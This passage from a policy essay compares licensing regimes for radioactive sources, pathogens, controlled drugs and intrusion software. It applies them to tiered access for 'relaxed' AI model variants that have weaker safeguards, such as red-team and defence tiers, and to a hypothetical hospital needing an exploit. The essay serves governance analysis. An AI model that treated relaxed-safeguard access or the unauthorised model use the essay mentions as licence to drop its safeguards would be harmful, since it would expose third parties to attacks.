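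GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that the commissioners split 2–2 in March 2024, with one seat vacant, and so never proposed the rule. The commission had also split 2–2 in 2009 on tracking category 3 sources. By September 2024, the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012. It did make a useful change in 2019, when it added questions about an applicant's security to its instructions for site visits.

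The two agencies disagree about which harms to count. The NRC considers deaths and immediate injuries from radiation, which a small dirty bomb would rarely cause. GAO also counts evacuation, cleanup and lost business. An accident at the University of Washington involving less than a category 3 amount of caesium led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs.

GAO puts the cost of tracking category 3 sources and licences at about $27 million over ten years. It cites Sandia National Laboratories studies that estimate the damage from a single radiological incident at $24 billion to $30 billion. At the lower figure, tracking would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one such incident over the decade by about 0.11 percentage points. If a category 3 source would do only $1 billion of damage, the required reduction is 2.7 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much tracking would reduce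 the chance of an attack. But the NRC put no value on the benefits in its analysis, so it couldn't show that the costs were too high.

The NRC is revising its regulations as a whole. In April 2026 it proposed changes to the security rules for categories 1 and 2 in *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* (2026) describes a separate proposal in May to create "standard general licenses" and remove what the commission calls anticompetitive barriers. Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026) explains that regulators would evaluate registrations for the new licence and conduct inspections comparable to those for existing licensees. Inspections can catch careless users, but a buyer using a fictitious company could disappear before being inspected.

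### Insiders

Employees with access to controlled goods can steal them without forging a licence. In April 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three radiography devices from his workplace. According to a court filing cited by GAO, he intended to release the radioactive material at a shopping mall, but police arrested him after a two-hour standoff. His employer had a legitimate use for the devices, so better checks on buyers would not have prevented the theft.

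The anthrax letters may also have been sent by an insider. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an army laboratory. Ivins had died in 2008 without standing trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the department was right, the attacker had the skill, facilities and permission that a licensing authority would look for.

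Someone with a clean record who is planning an attack would pass the FBI's security risk assessment. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, seven of whom were in the country unlawfully. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, so about 1 in 235 decisions was a refusal. The low refusal rate doesn't prove that the checks are useless, because people who know they would fail may not apply.

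For its most dangerous agents, the programme also requires laboratories to assess the suitability of staff before and during their access. Colleagues may notice threats or unexplained night work that no criminal record would reveal. But they may be reluctant to report a friend, and a laboratory may not want to lose a valuable scientist. Some protection therefore has to come from alarms, surveillance and rules that stop anyone from removing material alone.

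### Delay

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) puts drugs, such as heroin and LSD, in Schedule I if they have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use in the United States. To study one, researchers submit a plan that covers the purpose of the work, their qualifications, the amount of the drug and how they will store it. The DEA assesses security, while the health department assesses the scientist and the merits of the research. Researchers must keep inventories and report thefts and significant losses.

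The regulations allow 38 days for a decision. The DEA has seven days to forward the plan, the health department has 21 days to review it, and the DEA then has ten days to register the researcher or start formal proceedings to refuse. But Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, testified to Congress in 2020 that researchers had reported waits of more than a year for a new registration. She did not give an average.

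Congress tried to shorten the wait in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act. Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) describes a faster procedure based on notice to the DEA and, in some circumstances, a single registration for related research sites. The act also lets an institution's employees work under a colleague's registration, according to BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026). Researchers already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can begin an eligible project 30 days after sending notice. For other researchers, the DEA has 45 days to decide.

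Under the U.S. *HALT All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), a project qualifies only if it involves a drug that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared for investigational use, or if the health, defence or veterans' department conducts or funds it. This sensibly avoids a second full review of work that another agency has already examined. But a privately funded university laboratory may still have to use the ordinary procedure for an equally safe study.

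The change has also been slow to reach laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* explains that the act directs the Attorney General to issue rules. Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), an advocacy group, reports in *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* that the deadline passed without them. One researcher with a Schedule II registration sent the notice and received no reply. The researcher had also submitted an ordinary application as a precaution, so the reform added to the paperwork. This is a single case from a group that campaigns for easier access, but it shows why a legal right to begin after 30 days may not be enough for a scientist who fears prosecution. SSDP said in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* that researchers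 still lacked the promised access.

The government can also shorten delays by moving a drug to a less restricted schedule. In April 2026 it moved approved medicines containing marijuana, and marijuana products under state medical licences, from Schedule I to Schedule III, according to the FDA Law Blog (2026). Rescheduling helps everyone who works with those products, not only the researchers who meet the conditions of the notice procedure.

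New laboratories can also wait a long time for permission to handle pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program had 15 applications for new registrations in 2024, 12 of them left over from earlier years, and approved seven. The figures don't separate official delays from the time applicants took to build or repair their laboratories. Laboratories already registered got quicker answers, and the programme issued all 197 final inspection reports that year within its target of 30 business days.

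### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each country then controls under its own laws. In December 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They wanted to restrict the sale of spyware to repressive governments. The controls cover the systems that create, deliver and command such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

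In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The department would normally have refused licences for tools that supported attacks on undisclosed flaws. It received nearly 300 comments, many from security researchers and companies who said the draft would obstruct the people who repair software. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

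One objection was that the draft could punish careful behaviour. A researcher might have needed a licence to send details of an attack method privately to a foreign software maker so that it could repair the flaw before publication. The researcher could have posted the same details publicly without a licence, because published information is generally outside US export controls.

The department withdrew the draft and helped to renegotiate the international text. It issued new rules in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. They answered the main objections as follows:

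| Objection to the 2015 draft | Later answer |
|---|---|
| Reporting a flaw abroad could require a licence | In 2017 Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents |
| An attack can spread within hours, while a licence takes weeks | A licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports" lets exporters act without applying |
| Talking to a foreign colleague could count as an export | The exception covers most such conversations |
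| Defenders and attackers use the same tools | The exception depends on the destination, the customer and what the exporter knows about the purpose |

Exporters can't use the exception for embargoed destinations such as Iran or for most government customers in countries of concern such as China. The exception also limits sales to private customers in the countries of greatest concern, though exporters can still help them with disclosure and incident response. Exporters also can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

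The final rule suits security work much better than the draft did, but it relies heavily on the exporter's judgement. The department usually learns of a bad decision only afterwards, from an investigation or the exporter's own disclosure. An exporter that asks its customers few questions will have less reason to suspect them, although the regulations don't allow it to ignore obvious warning signs. If officials required an application for every export, they would see more of this trade, but the researchers had objected to that burden.

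The dispute took almost seven years to resolve. The United States did not put the intrusion software controls into force during that time, so the overly broad draft also delayed the restrictions on spyware.

### Displaced research

*Pathogen Security* cites an early warning from the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the laws of 2001 and 2002 could hinder research on vaccines and treatments for the diseases they were meant to guard against, and could leave society more vulnerable. Individual agencies have also added their own requirements. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes one example, the Defense Department's stricter security programme.

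The best-known attempt to measure the effect is a 2010 study in *PNAS* by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman. They compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the select agent rules don't cover.

Research on both select agents, Ebola and anthrax, grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more organisations working together. Authors also entered and left the field more often than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. The researchers had expected a few powerful institutions to take control of the field, but they did not find this. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria.

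The largest effect was on cost. For each million dollars of US research funding, scientists published a fifth to a half as many papers as before.

The laws probably caused some of this increase, because guards, inspections and record-keeping cost money. But the government also greatly expanded biodefence funding after the anthrax letters, and some of that money paid for new laboratories and product development, which produce few papers. Papers can also appear years after a grant. *Klebsiella* research did not have the same surge in funding, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the rules and the funding. The study is therefore good evidence that select agent research produced fewer papers per dollar, but much weaker evidence of how much the licensing contributed.

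Counting papers also misses projects that scientists never started. The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015, with small rises in 2022 and 2024. Laboratories may have left because of the rules, or because they finished their work or merged. The three that withdrew in 2024 told the programme they no longer needed the agents, but that would also be true of a laboratory that had switched to an unlisted microbe to avoid the paperwork.

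In a clearer example from security research, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a 2015 hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers were to demonstrate flaws in mobile phones so that manufacturers could fix them. The company blamed the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the Wassenaar controls. One case can't establish how common such decisions were, but it does show that uncertainty about a licence can stop legitimate work before any official has refused an application.

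## Should a public body license relaxed variants?

Under a licensing system, a public authority would decide who may use a relaxed variant, and developers could supply only the people it approved. The argument for such a system has four premises:

1. A relaxed variant lets its holder seriously harm third parties.
2. Those third parties have no voice in the contract between the developer and the customer.
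3. A seller should not be the sole judge of its buyers.
4. A public body could decide competently and in time.

The first three premises show at most that someone besides the developer should take part in the decision, and that could be an auditor or a professional association. To conclude that a public body should license access, supporters also have to show that a public body could do the work, and do it better than the alternatives.

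### Harm to third parties

The best objection to the first premise is that a licence may control the wrong thing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argued in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that regulators might do more good by controlling laboratories and materials. They noted that people feared home-made bioweapons in 2010, after a company created a synthetic genome, but the danger did not materialise. They also examined a much-publicised claim that chatbots could help students start a pandemic, and found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia.

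They were writing about the chatbots of 2023. Anthropic's benchmark of its access tiers supports the first premise for Red Team Access, but the premise is much weaker for Defense Access, where safeguards still stopped most of the multistage attacks. Requiring a licence for every relaxed variant would therefore burden many people who could do little extra harm.

### A voice for outsiders

Most sales go ahead without consulting outsiders, just as nobody consults pedestrians when a dealer sells a van. The law protects outsiders through criminal penalties and lawsuits, but those remedies come after the harm and may fail if an attacker is abroad or has no money. This is partly why governments require drivers to hold licences and insurance. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* similarly points out that the public could be relieved by Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos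 Preview, but no law would have protected them if Anthropic had decided otherwise.

A national licensing body would solve only part of this problem, because its officials answer to voters in one country. If an American body approved someone who then used a relaxed model to attack a clinic in Kenya, the clinic's patients would have no more influence over that body than over the developer.

### Sellers who vet their own buyers

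Banks check their own customers, and nobody needs a government licence to open an account. Companies that make DNA to order also screen orders for known pathogens, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests giving AI companies incentives to detect and prevent malicious use in a similar way.

However, banks must run the customer checks that the law requires, and officials can inspect and fine them, so they are not the sole judges of their customers. The example supports the third premise, which matters because a developer earns revenue from the customers it approves. But it also weakens the case for licensing, since a public standard with inspections might be enough.

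### Competence, speed and motive

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (May 2026), former White House adviser Dean Ball argues that governments are badly placed to control access to models that find software flaws. A software company nearly always wants its flaws fixed, but a government may want to keep some secret for espionage. An agency that shares this interest has a reason to withhold the model from the people who would fix them. Ball also expects a regulator with sole control to hoard models and face political interference.

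Ball has interests of his own. He was affiliated with Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on laws for private verification bodies, and by July he was at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

Events that spring fit his argument. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed expanding Mythos Preview access from about 50 organisations to about 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that officials were drafting paperwork that same week to expand the government's own access. This doesn't establish why the White House opposed the expansion. Bloomberg had just reported the unauthorised use of the model, and that was a good reason to worry about adding users.

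Legislators could reduce the conflict by giving the decision to an agency that does no hacking and by limiting its discretion. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes suitable limits that apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can reject a drug only on grounds set by Congress, and it has to explain the rejection in writing. The company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Ball doesn't want an FDA for AI, but these rules could apply to any licensing body.

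Ball also separates democratic questions, such as how much risk to accept, from technical ones, such as how serious a jailbreak is. Approving a customer involves both. Elected politicians can decide that hospitals should get access before advertising companies, but a trained reviewer has to decide whether a particular hospital's application is genuine.

Capacity is a further problem. In May, Ball put the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at less than $10 million. A draft bill in June would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That would be at least ten times as much per year. But the bill was about overseeing developers, and vetting customers would be extra work.

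A public body's workload depends mostly on how many tiers need a licence. If 100,000 organisations apply and each application takes four hours, the agency needs about 235 reviewers, each working 1,700 hours a year. If it handles only 500 applications for the most dangerous tier and spends 40 hours on each, it needs about 12. These figures are invented, but they show why a public body might manage the highest tier well and fail at the rest.

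Guha and colleagues also ask when an update changes a model so much that the developer needs a new licence. Developers replace their relaxed variants so often that a user whose licence named one version would need a new licence every few months. The FDA has been exploring ways to approve a range of future changes to a medical device in advance. An AI licence could similarly cover a tested level of capability and require a new review only when a model exceeds it.

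Finally, a licensing law would have to hold up in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that licensing AI models in the United States could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and under the rules on fair procedure. A customer who wanted a model's answers might make similar claims. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would help with the procedural challenge but might not defeat the free speech one.

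Together, the premises support a public licence for a small number of very dangerous capabilities, but not for every relaxed variant, because the first premise is weak for the lower tiers and a public body would struggle with the number of applicants.

### Hosted models and physical goods

Licences for pathogens and radioactive sources are tempting models to copy, but hosted access differs from a physical good in ways that help and hinder a regulator:

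| | Vial or radioactive source | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Record of use | Staff keep inventories, which can be wrong | The developer can log every request, if the customer has no exemption |
| Narrowing access | Hard once the customer has the material | The developer can block one kind of request |
| Withdrawal | Officials have to find and collect it | The developer can close the account at once |
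| Change after approval | Slow | A new version can arrive within weeks |
| Copying | A pathogen can grow, a radioactive source cannot | A customer can copy an answer in seconds |
| Reach of one decision | Usually one site | Possibly thousands of users in many countries |

These differences favour a quick, limited approval over a long initial investigation. An authority that wrongly gives a laboratory a dangerous pathogen may never recover it. With a hosted model, the authority could approve one task for three days, then review the log before extending the approval. Withdrawing approval wouldn't recover an exploit the customer had already copied, so the authority should be slower to approve work whose output is dangerous in itself.

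Hosting also makes a forged licence easier to catch. GAO's forgeries worked because suppliers didn't check them, but a developer's software could check a public register of licence holders every time a customer signed in.

Developers may eventually be able to restrict access more reliably than they can with refusals and classifiers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that uses a single training run to approximate several models trained on different data, so that different users could get different dual-use capabilities. The results suggest that a licence could unlock capabilities in one field without unlocking those in others. But the largest model tested had 5 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so the results don't show that the method works on the largest models.

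The last row of the table is the strongest reason for caution. An official who wrongly approves a laboratory gives one site the pathogen, but one who wrongly approves a category of users could give every account in that category the capability overnight. The authority could reverse the mistake just as quickly if someone noticed it.

### What published proposals would license

Most proposals would license something other than the customer. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would let an under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk".

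Other proposals focus on the company or the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal to require AI companies to hold public charters and get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill requiring developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. Either proposal could keep a dangerous model off the market, but neither article describes a way to decide which penetration testers should get access to it.

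Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, deal with users more directly. They divide AI systems into three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** has deliberately limited capabilities. Anyone can use it anonymously, and developers can publish its weights.
- **AI for Exploration** is for research and development. Users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring as capabilities increase.
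- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** is for vetted organisations and purposes. Developers keep the weights private and record all use.

A regulating body would give each system a score from 1 to 3 for capability, autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety. The system's tier is the highest of these scores:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)

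A system that scores 2 for capability but 3 for autonomy belongs in the third tier. Toh and Jain compare three possible decision-makers. They consider developers fast but unverified, and regulators authoritative but slow and imprecise. They recommend independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, with an international organisation to set common standards.

Toh and Jain's scheme fits relaxed variants poorly because it sorts systems mainly by capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so if one scores 3 for capability, the other probably does too. Good safeguards can widen access only within a tier. Read literally, the rules would therefore take Fable 5.2 away from the general public, which is much stricter than licensing Mythos 5.2.

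The model also lacks a procedure for vetting an applicant or hearing an appeal. Toh and Jain use curves to illustrate how access should shrink as risk grows, but the curves aren't based on measurements, so a regulator couldn't use them to set a threshold. The paper is most useful for its argument that people should decide separately how capable AI may become and who may use it.

### Four designs

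**Developer decision with outside audit** would change current practice least. The developer would approve customers, and an auditor would later check its files. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act required audits every six months and gave auditors full access to company records, staff and systems. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that one of the act's sponsors hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, but Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

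**Professional credentials accepted by all developers** would let a professional body, rather than each developer, decide who gets access. A security tester would pass an examination and a background check, and could lose the credential for misconduct. Independent researchers, who can't apply for the companies' higher tiers, would benefit most. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, contains the closest published idea, a call for shared standards for access to advanced models. RUSI argues that these standards would also help developers resist government pressure, because officials could no longer negotiate with each company separately.

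Evidence on licensing in other professions is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which licensing improved the quality of previously unregulated health services, and a White House report that found it reduced employment in licensed occupations. A professional body may also limit its membership to protect members' incomes. If it wrongly admits someone, every developer will accept that person.

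**Public approval for the highest tier only** would give Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government a legal basis and extend them to other developers. Officials could use intelligence that companies don't have, but they could also use approvals as leverage. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's terms for lifting the June controls, which included Anthropic's cooperation on releases of future models. A law could prevent such bargaining by listing the only permissible grounds for refusal.

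An independent access board would set common criteria, decide difficult cases and hear appeals. Its members could include security specialists, biologists and people from the hospitals and utilities that attackers target. Fixed terms for members and funding from a levy on all developers would protect the board from pressure by politicians and individual companies.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a related proposal, in which private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. In a later essay, Ball follows the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in arguing that these bodies should compete so that regulation keeps improving. Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient body. A single board avoids that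 problem but has less reason to work quickly.

The table gives a judgement of how each design would probably perform:

| | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Appeal | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with audit | Hours to weeks | Strong on the model, weaker on unfamiliar applicants | Weak until the audit | Only if the developer or the law provides one | Wherever the developer may sell |
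| Professional credentials | Immediate for holders, months for newcomers | Strong on skill, weak on each job's authorisation | Free of the seller, but not of the profession | Disciplinary panel | Good if countries accept each other's credentials |
| Public approval for the highest tier | Weeks or months | Strong on threats, reliant on the developer for the model | Free of sales, but not of politics | Agency and courts | Weak without agreements |
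| Independent board | Days, or hours with staff on call | Depends on funding | Potentially the strongest | Built in | Weak without agreements |

### A hospital under attack

Suppose a small hospital outside the United States discovers at night that intruders are in its network and have already encrypted some patient records. Its two security staff suspect a flaw in the hospital's imaging software and want a relaxed model to write an exploit, so that they can test which other machines are vulnerable.

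The hospital owns the machines, so authorisation should be simple. Confirming that the application came from the hospital is harder, because the intruders may control its email and could apply in its name. Whoever decides should call the hospital on a number from an independent source or ask the country's cyber agency to vouch for it.

Suppose the attack costs the hospital $200,000 a day and access would stop the damage. There is a 2% chance that the applicant is an impostor who would do $5 million of harm, and a check would catch 90% of impostors. The check would prevent an expected $90,000 of harm. If it takes a day, the expected cost of the delay is $196,000, so the check does more harm than good. If it takes an hour, the delay costs about $8,000 and the check is clearly worthwhile.

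**With developer decision and audit,** an on-call reviewer could approve the hospital within hours. But under Anthropic's current rules, the hospital would need Red Team Access to write an exploit, and a two-person team may not qualify for it quickly enough, or at all. Defense Access is quicker to get and may cover most of what the hospital needs. An auditor could later criticise a wrongful refusal, but that would be too late to help these patients.

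If access depended on professional credentials, the hospital's own staff probably wouldn't qualify. They could call a local specialist who already had access, which would be the fastest solution if the country had such specialists and the rules let them work for clients. Without such specialists, the hospital would have no way to get the model's help.

If a public body has to approve access only to the highest tier, who decides depends on where officials draw that tier's boundary. If exploit testing at a foreign hospital falls below it, the developer still decides. If the testing falls in the highest tier because hospitals count as critical infrastructure, American officials have to approve the request in the middle of the night, and they have no duty to the hospital's patients. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends schemes that preserve access for incident responders and operators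 of critical systems in allied states even when a government restricts everyone else. That would help the hospital only if its country were an ally.

**With an independent board,** a duty officer could grant 72 hours of fully logged access, limited to the hospital's own machines. RUSI likewise recommends giving users only what they need and setting an end date. But the board would need staff at all hours, the power to instruct the developer and a foreign agency willing to respond.

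No design works well if the first application arrives during an attack. The best arrangement would be to approve regional response teams in advance under a common credential and have a board handle applications from hospitals without one of these teams. Public officials could still control the few capabilities that neither the hospitals nor their responders need.

### Looser rivals and open weights

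A strict licence is of limited use if applicants can get the same capability from a less careful developer. A government can apply its rules to every developer that serves customers in its territory, but Guha and colleagues expect overseas companies to be hard to control. Agreements between the countries where the leading developers operate would cover much of the market. They would also prevent a developer from losing customers because its country acted first.

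People can use open-weight models without anyone's permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro six days before the Journal reported that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos. Toh and Jain would keep the most capable weights private, but they accept that some will leak and that developers in some countries will publish theirs anyway. They expect access rules to make such releases rarer but not to end them.

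Ball proposes restricting a new model's cyber capabilities only if they exceed those of the best open-weight model in the world. Officials would raise this threshold whenever a better open model appeared. A licensing body could use the same threshold for relaxed variants, so that users wouldn't need permission for capabilities they could get by downloading an open model. The body should first test the open model on the licensed task, because a model that writes code well may still be poor at multistage attacks.

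This would keep the list of licensed capabilities short, and items might stay on it for only a few months. The first capability on the list may therefore stop being scarce before the agency is set up. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and attention from better cyber defences. The small hospital would need those defences under any of the four designs, because its attackers may be using a model that no authority can withdraw.
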